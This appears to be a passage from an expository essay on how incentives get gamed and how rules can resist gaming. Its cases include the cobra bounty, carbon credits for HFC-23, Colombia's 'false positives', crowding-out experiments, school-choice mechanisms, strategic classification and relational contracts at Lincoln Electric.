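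In the better-known story, the British in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred them, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after it in 2001. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* looked for the source and found a bounty in Madras, not Delhi. The Madras government paid two annas for each venomous snake from 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 to 425,057 in a year. In May 1873 the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but added that the supply of wild ones seemed unlimited.

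In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards for killing snakes because they would put "a premium on breeding" them, though it cited no case of this happening. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that such breeding was highly improbable. It thought the rumour came from people who found snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, wrote in 1891 that snakes took too long to grow for breeding to be profitable.

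The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a cobra-breeding operation or a prosecution. The society is a conservation group with a cause, its article is not peer reviewed, and its records come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so the article does not rule out cobra breeding in Delhi. But nobody has produced evidence of it, and Hanoi is the better example.

### Paying factories to destroy a gas

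Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts HFC-23's warming effect at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a factory that destroyed the gas could earn credits for the emissions it had prevented and sell those credits to polluters elsewhere.

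Suppose, using invented figures, that destroying one tonne of waste gas earns 12,000 credits, that each credit sells for $1, and that producing and destroying an extra tonne costs $2,000. The factory then makes $10,000 on every extra tonne it produces just to destroy. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that the real credits could be worth more than the main product cost to make. This also harms the climate, even though the extra tonne never reaches the air, because buyers of the credits are allowed to emit another 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

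*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) studied plants in developing countries that earned credits through the Clean Development Mechanism. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme's safeguards against inflated claims had evidently failed.

A parallel scheme covered industrialised countries. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas, raised its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by doing so. At at least two of the plants, output of the main product did not rise to match, so business growth does not explain the extra gas there. Schneider estimated that four Russian plants had issued 28 to 33 million excess credits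 since 2011. From 2013, the European Union refused to accept HFC-23 credits in its carbon market.

### Colombia's "false positives"

After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, the army rewarded soldiers with money, holidays, medals and promotion for killing guerrillas. Soldiers then murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They lured victims to remote places, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. Investigators found one body with its boots on the wrong feet. The victims were often homeless people, petty criminals or people with mental illness.

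A secret army directive of November 2005 set out a scale of payments with few controls, according to Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*. The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received them. It capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. No superior had to approve an operation in advance, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned 15 days' leave and that soldiers tried to "earn" holidays when important dates approached.

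The main risk these soldiers took in making a false claim was punishment, which was very unlikely. The same investigator, Philip Alston, reported estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

Acemoglu and colleagues used records kept by a Jesuit research centre, which relied on the press and local clergy, not on the army. The records show 0.010 cases of false positives per municipality per year before 2003, 0.132 between 2003 and 2008, and 0.007 after 2008. By then, a scandal over 22 murdered men from Soacha, near Bogotá, had led the government to change the rules. Genuine combat killings were about as frequent in the reward years as before, at 0.44 cases against 0.41, so heavier fighting does not explain the rise in murders.

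The increase was larger in brigades commanded by colonels, who needed results to win a difficult promotion to general, than in those commanded by generals. It was also larger where a high share of complaints were against judicial officials, which the researchers took as a sign of weak courts. They do not claim that either comparison proves cause, and the differences explain only part of the total, since false positives also rose under generals and where courts were better. Their estimates imply that replacing every colonel with a general would have reduced false positives by about 6.5%, and that bringing all the courts up to the best standard would have reduced them by about 10%.

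The Jesuit centre documented 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, a count that Acemoglu and colleagues regard as conservative. The United Nations human rights office thought there might have been 5,000. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that Colombia created to try crimes from the conflict, put the number at at least 6,402 between 2002 and 2008. The army had rewarded a number that its own soldiers supplied, as with the American body counts in Vietnam. Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible improvement in security in the municipalities with more colonels.

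### Blood and the case against paying for it

Colombia's rewards motivated soldiers, with terrible results. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, worried that payment might instead reduce people's motivation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where donors gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where some sold it. He argued that payment discourages people who would have given blood out of generosity, and that it makes blood less safe because a person who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness.

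Arrow objected in a 1972 review that Titmuss had not explained why letting some people sell blood should make others less willing to give it. Comparing two countries could not settle the question, because their health systems differed in many ways besides payment.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson later tested the claim in Sweden for *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008). They invited people to take the health examination for new donors. Without payment 43% agreed, but with an offer of about $7 only 33% did. The overall difference could have been chance, but the fall among women, from 52% to 30%, is unlikely to be. The fall disappeared when people could give the money to charity.

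### The Haifa day-care centres

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known evidence of crowding-out in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when they came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

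Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents rose at the six centres with a fine and settled at almost twice its earlier level. It hardly changed at the other four. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and parents kept coming late as often as when they had to pay.

Suppose a parent feels bad about keeping a teacher waiting and would pay 15 shekels to avoid the feeling. If a fine of 10 shekels makes her think of the extra time as something she has bought, her guilt disappears and being late costs her 10 shekels instead of the equivalent of 15. A fine of 40 would have kept her punctual even without the guilt. So a fine backfires when it deters less than the motive it replaces. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt does not return, neither one deters her from being late.

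The study covered only ten centres. The researchers watched for only four weeks after the fine ended, so nobody knows whether parents later returned to their old habits. Guilt may not be the explanation. The parents' contract with the centre did not say what would happen if they came late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. Once the centre set a fine of 10 shekels, they would have known that the penalty was much milder, and they would still have known this after the fine ended.

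### What a reward tells people

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a general theory on this idea in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). The principal often knows more than the agent about the task or the agent's ability, so the agent may draw conclusions about either from the offer of a reward.

In a simplified example, a task is worth 6 to a worker for its own sake. On the same scale, she rates the effort at 2 if the task is pleasant and 8 if it is not, and she thinks the two equally likely. She expects an effort of 5 on average, so she agrees to do the task unpaid. Her employer then offers a bonus of 3, and she believes that employers offer bonuses only for unpleasant work. She now expects an effort of 8, but the task is worth 9 to her with the bonus, so she still agrees. If the bonus later stops, she refuses the task she would once have done unpaid, because 6 is less than 8.

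*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) adds a second reason that payments can backfire. People give blood partly to show themselves and others that they are generous, and a payment makes the act look less generous. This would explain why the fall disappeared when Swedish donors could pass the money to charity.

### The psychologists' dispute

Psychologists had been testing a similar idea since about 1970. In a typical experiment, students work on an interesting puzzle, and researchers pay half of them. The researchers then find a reason to leave each student alone with the puzzle and some magazines, and time how long the student keeps playing with no prospect of payment.

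Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such studies in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewarding people just for taking part reduced the free time they later spent on the task by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewarding them for finishing the task reduced it by 0.36 and rewarding them for doing it well reduced it by 0.28, while praise increased it by 0.33.

Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce replied in 2001 with a meta-analysis of 145 studies, subtitled "The Myth Continues". They found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks. Rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks when people expected them and received them regardless of how well they did, but not when the rewards depended on reaching a set standard.

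The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Deci and colleagues did not expect rewards to reduce interest in a dull task, because people had no interest in it to begin with. Both sides accepted that paying people merely for doing something they enjoy can make them do less of it afterwards. They still disagreed about rewards for good performance, which most employers would care about more. An experiment that measures how long people continue a task after payment stops does not show how hard they work while they are being paid.

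### Tests outside the laboratory

In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022), Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce reviewed more than a hundred earlier tests and found conflicting results. Many of the experiments could not show whether people slowed down after pay stopped because they had lost interest, or because they were tired or annoyed at losing money they had come to expect. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran a field experiment designed to remove these problems, and its results did not support the idea that pay undermines performance.

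Later evidence on blood donation also goes against Titmuss. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Drives collected more blood when they offered donors gifts, and more still when the gifts were worth more. Staff did not turn away a larger share of people as ineligible. But many of the extra donors had switched from neighbouring drives that offered no gifts, so the total blood supply rose by less than the gains at the drives with gifts.

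The three economists reviewed the field evidence in *Science* in 2013. Of the 19 rewards tested, 18 raised donations, and there was little sign that the extra blood was less safe. Most of the rewards were things like gift cards or a day off work, offered to people who already thought of themselves as donors. Titmuss was writing about cash paid to strangers, at a time when laboratories could not reliably test blood for hepatitis. The results show that a reward need not drive donors away or make blood less safe, though Titmuss may still have been right about the America of 1970.

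### When crowding-out is likely

Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), helps to reconcile these results, because a tiny payment lowered performance and a larger one raised it. They asked students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were paid nothing per question answered about 28 correctly. Those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got 23 right, and those paid one shekel got about 35. Tripling the rate to three shekels added nothing.

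Crowding-out is most likely when people already do something for their own reasons and the new payment or fine is small. It is also more likely if the payment or fine changes what they believe, for instance by suggesting that lateness is acceptable or that a task is unpleasant. The effect may last after the payment or fine ends. The risk is greater when offering volunteers a few dollars than when setting a piece rate for tree planters, who do the work for money.

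Fines usually discourage behaviour and payments usually encourage it when the sum is large or when people had little other motive to lose. In 2002 Ireland put a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by about 90%. The tax was far smaller than the fine in Haifa, but few shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag. A small charge can therefore work very well, but its size alone does not show whether it will.

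## Designing rules and measures that are harder to game

The officials who paid for rat tails in Hanoi and for dead guerrillas in Colombia relied on claims from the people they paid, who gained by lying. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. They have found some very good ones, mostly for cases where the principal needs information rather than effort.

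### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Ann, £80 to Bob and £60 to Carol, and each knows only their own value. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the highest bidder pays their own bid, so Ann gains nothing by bidding £100. She has to guess what Bob will bid and go slightly higher. If she guesses too low, Bob gets the painting even though she values it more.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ann values a painting at £100, Bob at £80 and Carol at £60, and all three bid honestly, Ann pays £80 and gains £20. Any other bid above £80 would leave her paying the same, and a bid below £80 would lose her the painting. Bob could win only by bidding more than £100, and he would then pay £100 and lose £20. Carol would lose £40 in the same way. A bidder's own bid decides only whether she buys at the highest price anyone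 else has offered. An honest bid wins her the painting exactly when that price is below her value.

This is true whatever the other bidders do, so the auction is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting what they want or know. Weitzman's forecasting scheme was incentive compatible as long as managers ignored the future. Incentive compatibility is a broader term than strategy-proofness, because it also covers rules under which honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest too.

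A strategy-proof rule, under which no one acting alone can gain by lying, can still fail if people collude. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ann can pay Bob, the only other bidder, to lower his bid to £60, and then win the painting for £60. People may also not see that honest bidding is best. John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993 that more than half of the bids in their laboratory second-price auctions were above the object's value to the bidder.

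The revelation principle explains why economists concentrate on rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Consider a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If there are three bidders, and their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, each does best by bidding two-thirds of her value. The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and enter two-thirds of each as a bid. If a bidder could gain by misreporting her value, she could also have gained by bidding differently in the original auction, but her bid there was already the best one. The same argument applies to other rules, so whatever a principal can achieve when people respond strategically to a rule, it can also achieve with a rule under which they tell the truth. The principle assumes that reporting takes no money or effort and that the principal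 uses the reports only as it promised.

### School places in Boston

Until 2005, Boston assigned places in its public schools by a rule that punished some parents for ranking schools honestly. Families ranked up to five schools. Each school first admitted the children who had ranked it first, in order of priority, until it was full. Priority went mainly to children who had a sibling at the school or lived within walking distance, and a lottery broke ties. Any remaining places then went to children who had ranked the school second, and so on. A child who missed her first choice could therefore lose a place at her second choice to children with lower priority who had ranked that school first.

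Suppose three schools have one place each. Maya and Tom like Park best, then River, then Hill. Zoe likes River best, then Park, then Hill. Park gives priority to Zoe, then Tom, then Maya, while River gives priority to Maya, then Zoe, then Tom. The old rule and its replacement, deferred acceptance, produce these results:

| Child | Old rule, all honest | Old rule, Maya puts River first | Deferred acceptance, all honest |
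|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Hill | River | River |
| Tom | Park | Park | Hill |
| Zoe | River | Hill | Park |

Under the old rule, if Maya honestly lists Park as her favourite, she loses it to Tom and then finds that Zoe has taken River, even though Maya had priority there. She does better by pretending that River is her favourite.

Deferred acceptance prevents this by making every place provisional until the end. Park holds its place for Tom and turns Maya down. Maya applies to River, which gives her the place it was holding for Zoe. Zoe applies to Park, which takes her and turns Tom down. River refuses Tom as well, so he goes to Hill. Maya lost nothing by trying for Park first, and in general no child can gain by misreporting their preferences.

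*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how economists persuaded city officials, who at first doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority. The city's own guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools".

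The Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Those 45 wasted a choice, because the school was certain to fill with children who had ranked it first. A parents' group in the west of the city warned its members about this mistake, but other families had no such advice. Of 15,135 pupils in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 782 of these got no place at any school they had listed. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a place just by deleting their second choice, though the economists could count only mistakes that were visible without knowing what a family really wanted.

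Under the old rule, between 77% and 86% of pupils, depending on the grade, got their stated first choice. The figure was high partly because parents had stopped naming the schools they liked best, so it made the rule look more successful than it was. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues argued that a strategy-proof rule would also be fairer, because it protects families who do not know how to choose strategically. This argument was important in the school committee's July 2005 decision to change the rule. According to Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, England had a similar rule until it became illegal in 2007.

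Deferred acceptance can leave pupils wanting to swap schools, as in the example, where Maya ends up at River and Zoe at Park. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule that the economists offered Boston, would let them swap. But Maya would then have a place at Park ahead of Tom, who had higher priority there, and the city chose deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth showed that when lotteries break ties between pupils, no rule can remove the resulting inefficiency without giving pupils a reason to misreport their preferences.

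### The limits of honest rules

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, are rare. Their theorem covers any rule that chooses one of three or more options from people's rankings without using chance, provided that people may rank the options in any order and each option can win. Under any such rule, either one person always gets her top choice, whatever the others want, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

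Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by not voting for their first choice. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. If the candidate with the most votes wins and everyone votes for their first choice, A wins with four votes. But if C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins with five, and they prefer B to A.

The second-price auction and deferred acceptance avoid the theorem because they do not have to handle every possible ranking. The auction assumes that Ann cares only about whether she gets the painting and what she pays, not about who gets it if she loses. Deferred acceptance assumes that each child cares only about her own place, and it is strategy-proof only for pupils. If schools could choose their own pupils, they might gain by misreporting whom they want, but in Boston the city set the priorities.

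These rules also elicit only reports, not effort. Deferred acceptance can reveal which schools parents prefer but gives teachers no direct reason to teach better. The helpline's advisers could truthfully report how difficult each call was and still not try hard to solve the caller's problem. To motivate effort it cannot see, a principal still has to attach a reward to some measure, and can only make that measure harder to game.

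### Weaker rewards, smoother rewards, more measures

The simplest precaution is to tie less pay to a bad measure. Baker showed that the less closely a measure matches the goal, the less pay should depend on it. But people then also do less of the useful work that the measure does capture, as Shearer's tree planters did on fixed wages.

A principal can also remove thresholds. If the helpline replaces a £200 bonus for closing 400 calls a month with 50p per call, an adviser who closes 400 still earns £200 but gains nothing by holding a case over until next month. The change also removes the extreme pressure near the target. The measure is no better, however, because she can still log false calls, and each one now earns her 50p whatever her monthly total. With the threshold, an adviser stuck on 300 had little reason to log them.

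Using several measures can correct a distortion, not just limit it. In Baker's example, each unit of effort earned 3 points if spent on closing calls but only 1 if spent on solving problems, though both were equally valuable. This limited the company to 80% of the possible surplus. Suppose the company adds a second measure that rises by 1 point for each unit of effort on solving problems and is unaffected by effort on closing calls. If it gives this measure double weight, both kinds of effort earn 3 points per unit, and the company can achieve the whole surplus by paying a third of a unit of money per point.

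Adding a second measure helps only if that measure is itself hard to game, and every extra measure makes results depend more on luck and gives people something else to check. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research by Paul Niehaus and others, which found that using more indicators of poverty can make welfare benefits less likely to reach the poor. Corrupt officials decide who qualifies, and a longer list makes their decisions harder for anyone else to verify. People also adapt to new questions. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

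### Paying for rank

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a way to pay teachers that avoids both pass marks and predictable tests. The scheme groups each pupil with others who started from a similar level. In a group of five pupils from different schools, a pupil who outscores three of the other four at the end of the year has beaten 75% of them. Her teacher's bonus depends on the average of these percentages across the class. Because weak pupils compete only with other weak pupils, helping one of them past a rival counts for as much as helping a strong pupil past one. Barlevy and Neal show that, under certain conditions, this leads teachers to put the socially optimal amount of effort into each pupil.

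Only the order of the scores matters, so the authorities can write a completely new test every year. Comparing scores from year to year would require tests with similar content and format, which teachers can learn to predict. In the earlier version of their paper, Barlevy and Neal (2011) therefore recommend a separate test without consequences to track whether pupils in general are improving. Ranks cannot show this, since they stay the same if everybody improves equally. Education authorities have to pay for two tests, but they can change the one with consequences every year without disrupting the tracking. In the United States, the federal NAEP test already tracks pupils' general progress.

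An experiment in western China assigned mathematics teachers in 216 primary schools to a comparison group or to one of three bonus schemes based on ranking. *Pay by Design* reports that pay for percentile worked better than ranking teachers by their classes' average scores or average gains, and that it benefited pupils of all levels within a class. *Designing Effective Performance Pay* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that rewarded teachers for getting pupils past several levels of proficiency. After two years, both schemes had raised the scores of weak and strong pupils, but the simpler one was easier to run and more cost-effective.

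These results are compatible because the simpler schemes differed. The one in China rewarded the class average, which did not direct teachers towards any particular pupil, whereas the one in Tanzania had several thresholds, so most children probably had one within reach. Several thresholds approximate a smooth reward and may be good enough. Paying for rank also carries a risk that the trials were not designed to measure, which is that competing teachers can all do less work and keep the same ranks, as the fruit pickers did. This risk is greatest when competitors work side by side. Ranking teachers against others from many schools makes it much harder for them to agree to do less.

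### Keeping the measure secret

Teachers cannot teach to a test if they don't know what is on it, but secrecy can also discourage them and their pupils. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) explains when secrecy helps. Take the mathematics course with 200 skills again, of which the exam tests 80. Suppose a pupil gains 10 units of benefit for each tested skill she knows, and her effort is measured in the same units. If she knows which 80 skills will appear, she learns only those, as long as each takes less than 10 units of effort. If she doesn't know, each skill has a 40% chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 4 units on average. A pupil who needs 3 units of effort per skill then learns all 200, while one who needs 6 learns none.

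Lazear concludes that schools should announce what a test will cover for pupils who find learning hard and keep it vague for those who find it easy. He applies the same reasoning to speeding. If there are many police or fines are high, secret patrols make drivers slow down everywhere. If there are few police and fines are small, it is better to announce where the police are, because drivers will at least slow down there.

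In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) argue that concentrating enforcement on randomly chosen days can deter more people than spreading it evenly. Suppose drivers slow down only if they have at least a 20% chance of being caught, and the police have enough officers for 10%. If the police spread the officers evenly, they deter nobody. If they pick half of the days at random, announce them and move all patrols to those days, doubling the number, they deter everyone on those days. The paper reports evidence for several of the theory's predictions.

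A principal can also keep details of the reward secret. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an agent who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the principal does not. If both pay the same, she does only the easier one. Suppose instead that one task will pay 3 per unit of effort and the other 1, and that the principal won't reveal which is which until the work is finished. With ten units of effort, she earns either 30 or 10 if she does only one task, and 20 if she divides her effort equally. An agent who dislikes risk will therefore divide her effort more evenly. An agent who doesn't mind risk will still do only the easier task, because each pays 2 on average.

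A secret pay scheme gets the principal more balanced work only by making the agent worry about her pay, and the principal normally has to compensate her for that. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which the secret scheme is still better, but their argument is theoretical. The best field evidence for unpredictable checks comes from experiments such as the one in Gujarat, where engineers re-measured a random sample of auditors' readings. Everyone there knew the rules, and only the choice of readings was secret. Keeping the rules themselves secret is harder to defend than making random checks under known rules.

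People who are judged by a secret rule cannot easily find out how to improve or show that a decision was wrong. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) point out in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Those with the most to gain also tend to discover secret rules. The paper cites a Bloomberg report that a fraudster studied a digital lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in one day.

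Disclosing a rule can also make it easier to game. In Colombia, local officials learnt the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover estimated that the resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. A strategy-proof rule avoids this problem. Boston, for example, could publish every detail of deferred acceptance without giving anyone a way to exploit it, but few measures of performance or need are strategy-proof.

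### Scores that allow for gaming

A principal who must publish a rule can rely less on data that people can change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why, and a simplified example gives the idea. Suppose a lender estimates how reliable borrowers are from their bank records. The more weight the lender gives the records, the more borrowers tidy them up, and some are better at this than others:

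record = reliability + b × skill at tidying

Here b is the weight the lender gives the record. Let reliability have a variance of 1 and skill at tidying an unrelated variance of 2. If the lender adjusts for the averages, its mean squared error is:

(1 − b)² + 2b⁴

| Weight on the record | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2 |

Before borrowers tidied their records, the records were a perfect guide and the right weight on them was 1. Once borrowers respond, keeping that weight is worse than ignoring the records. The best weight is 0.5. But borrowers tidy so little at 0.5 that the lender would then do better with a weight of 0.67, so it will be tempted to raise it. If borrowers expect this, they tidy more, and the weight settles at 0.59, where the lender does worse than at 0.5. The lender therefore gains by publicly committing to put less weight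 on the records than it will later want to.

Many companies instead keep refitting their rules to the latest data. A lender that started at 1 would move to 0.33, then 0.82, then 0.43, and would get close to 0.59 only after many rounds. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, refitting never settled. Each new rule fitted the previous round's data well, then failed when people responded to it.

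Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) treat it as a game in which a "Jury" announces a rule and a "Contestant" may alter his details before the Jury applies it. Suppose applicants with a true score of 70 or more deserve to pass, raising a score by a point takes one unit of effort, and passing is worth ten units. If the Jury sets the pass mark at 80, reaching it is worth the effort for everyone from 70 upwards and for nobody below 70. The Jury makes no mistakes, but applicants between 70 and 80 have to spend effort on looking better than they are, which is wasted unless they learn something by raising their scores. The rule also depends on everyone needing the same effort to raise a score. If a tutor lets richer applicants gain 20 points with the effort others need for 10, one with a true score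 of 62 will pass.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules for certain kinds of manipulation cost. No known method solves every case of the problem in a reasonable time, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a locally best rule can be too hard. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), by Hennessy and Goodhart himself, shows how to choose a prediction rule that accounts for manipulation when the cost of manipulating is known.

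Principals rarely know how costly it is for people to change a given behavior, so Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya. They gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, as digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks the app offered money for changing one habit, such as receiving more calls. People changed some habits much more readily than others. According to the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), making extra calls was about 14 times as costly to people as sending the same number of extra texts.

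The researchers used these costs to build rules for guessing things like a person's income, and offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were high earners. A standard rule would have deducted about half a shilling for every text sent. The rule that accounted for gaming deducted only a tenth of a shilling, because texting less is easy, but kept most of the weight on calls.

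Some participants saw the formula and could try different numbers of calls and texts on a calculator, while others learnt only what the app was trying to guess. Seeing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, and that of rules designed to account for gaming by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points). An organisation that uses such rules can therefore explain its decisions and lose less accuracy, at least when the rewards are small and it can test how people respond. A trick that the tests had not covered could still defeat the rule. Participants who described themselves as good with technology also found it easier to change their recorded behaviour, so publishing the formula did not give everyone an equal chance to benefit.

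## Judgement, trust and professional norms

A supervisor who sits near a helpline adviser can often tell whether the adviser explains things clearly and writes notes that help colleagues. The company could not prove either in court, so it cannot write an enforceable formula that rewards these skills. It can still promise the adviser a bonus if the supervisor thinks she has done well. This is a relational contract, which no court can enforce but both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship.

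### How much a company can credibly promise

Suppose the company promises a bonus of B at the end of the year, and the adviser earns it. If the company refuses to pay, it saves B. But she will not believe its promises again, so it loses the yearly surplus, S, that the promise made possible. Let d be the weight the company puts on next year, so that £1 next year is worth £d today. The loss is then worth:

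dS + d²S + d³S + … = S × d/(1 − d)

The promise is credible only if B is no larger than this. With a surplus of 1, a company with d = 0.9 can credibly promise a bonus of up to 9, and one with d = 0.5 can promise up to 1.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) derive this limit in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* and add that d can include the chance that the relationship ends. A company that discounts the future at 5% a year can promise up to 20 times the yearly surplus. If it also has a 10% chance of closing each year, it can promise only 6 times the surplus. A company in trouble can therefore promise less just when it may most want extra effort.

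Baker and colleagues think IBM moved from promises to formulas in the way their model predicts. IBM had long promised its staff lifetime employment, but in the early 1990s it expected lower profits and pushed people to retire early, and many doubted that these retirements were voluntary. It then reorganised itself into units that it judged by revenue, profit and similar figures. IBM may have had other reasons for the change.

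Workers often don't know how much their employer values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) shows that an employer who sets the terms may want to pretend that her alternatives to the relationship are worse than they are. The worker then believes a large promise, and the employer breaks it.

Jonathan Levin worked out the best form for such promises in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). When effort is hidden, the best contract pays the whole bonus for a good enough result and nothing otherwise, because this gets the most effort from the limited bonus the company can credibly promise. This brings back a threshold and the pressure that comes with it. If only the company can judge the result, it could lie to avoid paying the bonus. Levin found that the best contract then ends the relationship after a bad result, so that a company that lies loses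 the worker.

### Formulas can weaken promises or support them

A company that breaks its promise can go back to paying by a formula, so it has less to lose when the formula is better. Paying by the helpline's score for closed calls and solved problems achieved 80% of the best possible surplus. If the promise would achieve all of it, breaking the promise costs the company 0.2 a year instead of 1. With d = 0.9, the largest credible bonus falls from 9 to 1.8. In Baker and colleagues' model, a good enough formula can make every promise unbelievable, including one that would have achieved the full surplus.

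The opposite happens if the company could not survive on the formula alone. It would have to close after breaking its word, so anything that makes the relationship more profitable, including a better formula, lets it promise more. Baker and colleagues find cases in which a formula and a promise work only when combined.

### Lincoln Electric

Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment near Cleveland, Ohio, combines piece rates with supervisors' judgement. It has paid most of its factory workers by the piece since 1914, and it added a yearly bonus in 1934. Executives decide the total payout, according to *A $12 billion manufacturing powerhouse has avoided layoffs for 70 years* (Colvin, 2023). Supervisors rate each worker twice a year on output, quality, dependability and cooperation, and the ratings determine each worker's share. The average bonus in 2022 was about $37,500, or 67% of base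 pay.

If Lincoln discounts the future at 10% a year, a bonus of that size is credible as long as the relationship is worth at least $3,750 more per worker each year than the alternative. That seems plausible. The company claims to have been more than twice as productive as other manufacturers since 1945, and Sharplin, Schuler and Werner (2018) write in *The Lincoln Electric Company* that outside information tends to support the claim.

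Lincoln also promises not to cut a piece rate unless the way of doing the job changes. Without this promise, fast workers would expect a lower rate next year and hold back, as Soviet managers did. Since the 1950s it has promised not to lay off established workers in its original Ohio factories for lack of business. In return, these workers accept overtime in booms and weeks as short as 30 hours in slumps.

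The bonus came under pressure in 1992, when losses in Europe left Lincoln close to defaulting on its loans. Donald Hastings had just become chief executive. In *Creative Management Transforms People into Profits*, he recalls asking the American factories to increase production to get the company through the crisis, and says that 450 people gave up a total of 614 weeks of holiday. The company borrowed money to pay the bonus. Hastings is praising his own decision, but Sharplin and colleagues also report the borrowing. *Lincoln Electric Co* reports losses in 1992 and 1993, followed by record sales and earnings in 1994. Skipping the bonus would have saved cash immediately but risked the trust built by 58 years of kept promises.

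Other companies often ask Lincoln how its system works, but Lincoln knows of none that has adopted all of it. Lincoln could not use the whole system in countries such as the Netherlands, where the law restricts performance pay. Its executives told Colvin that some new employees leave because they doubt they will get the bonus or don't want to wait for it. Lincoln is famous because it kept its promises, so its example shows that such a system can work but not how often.

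### Supervisors who judge badly

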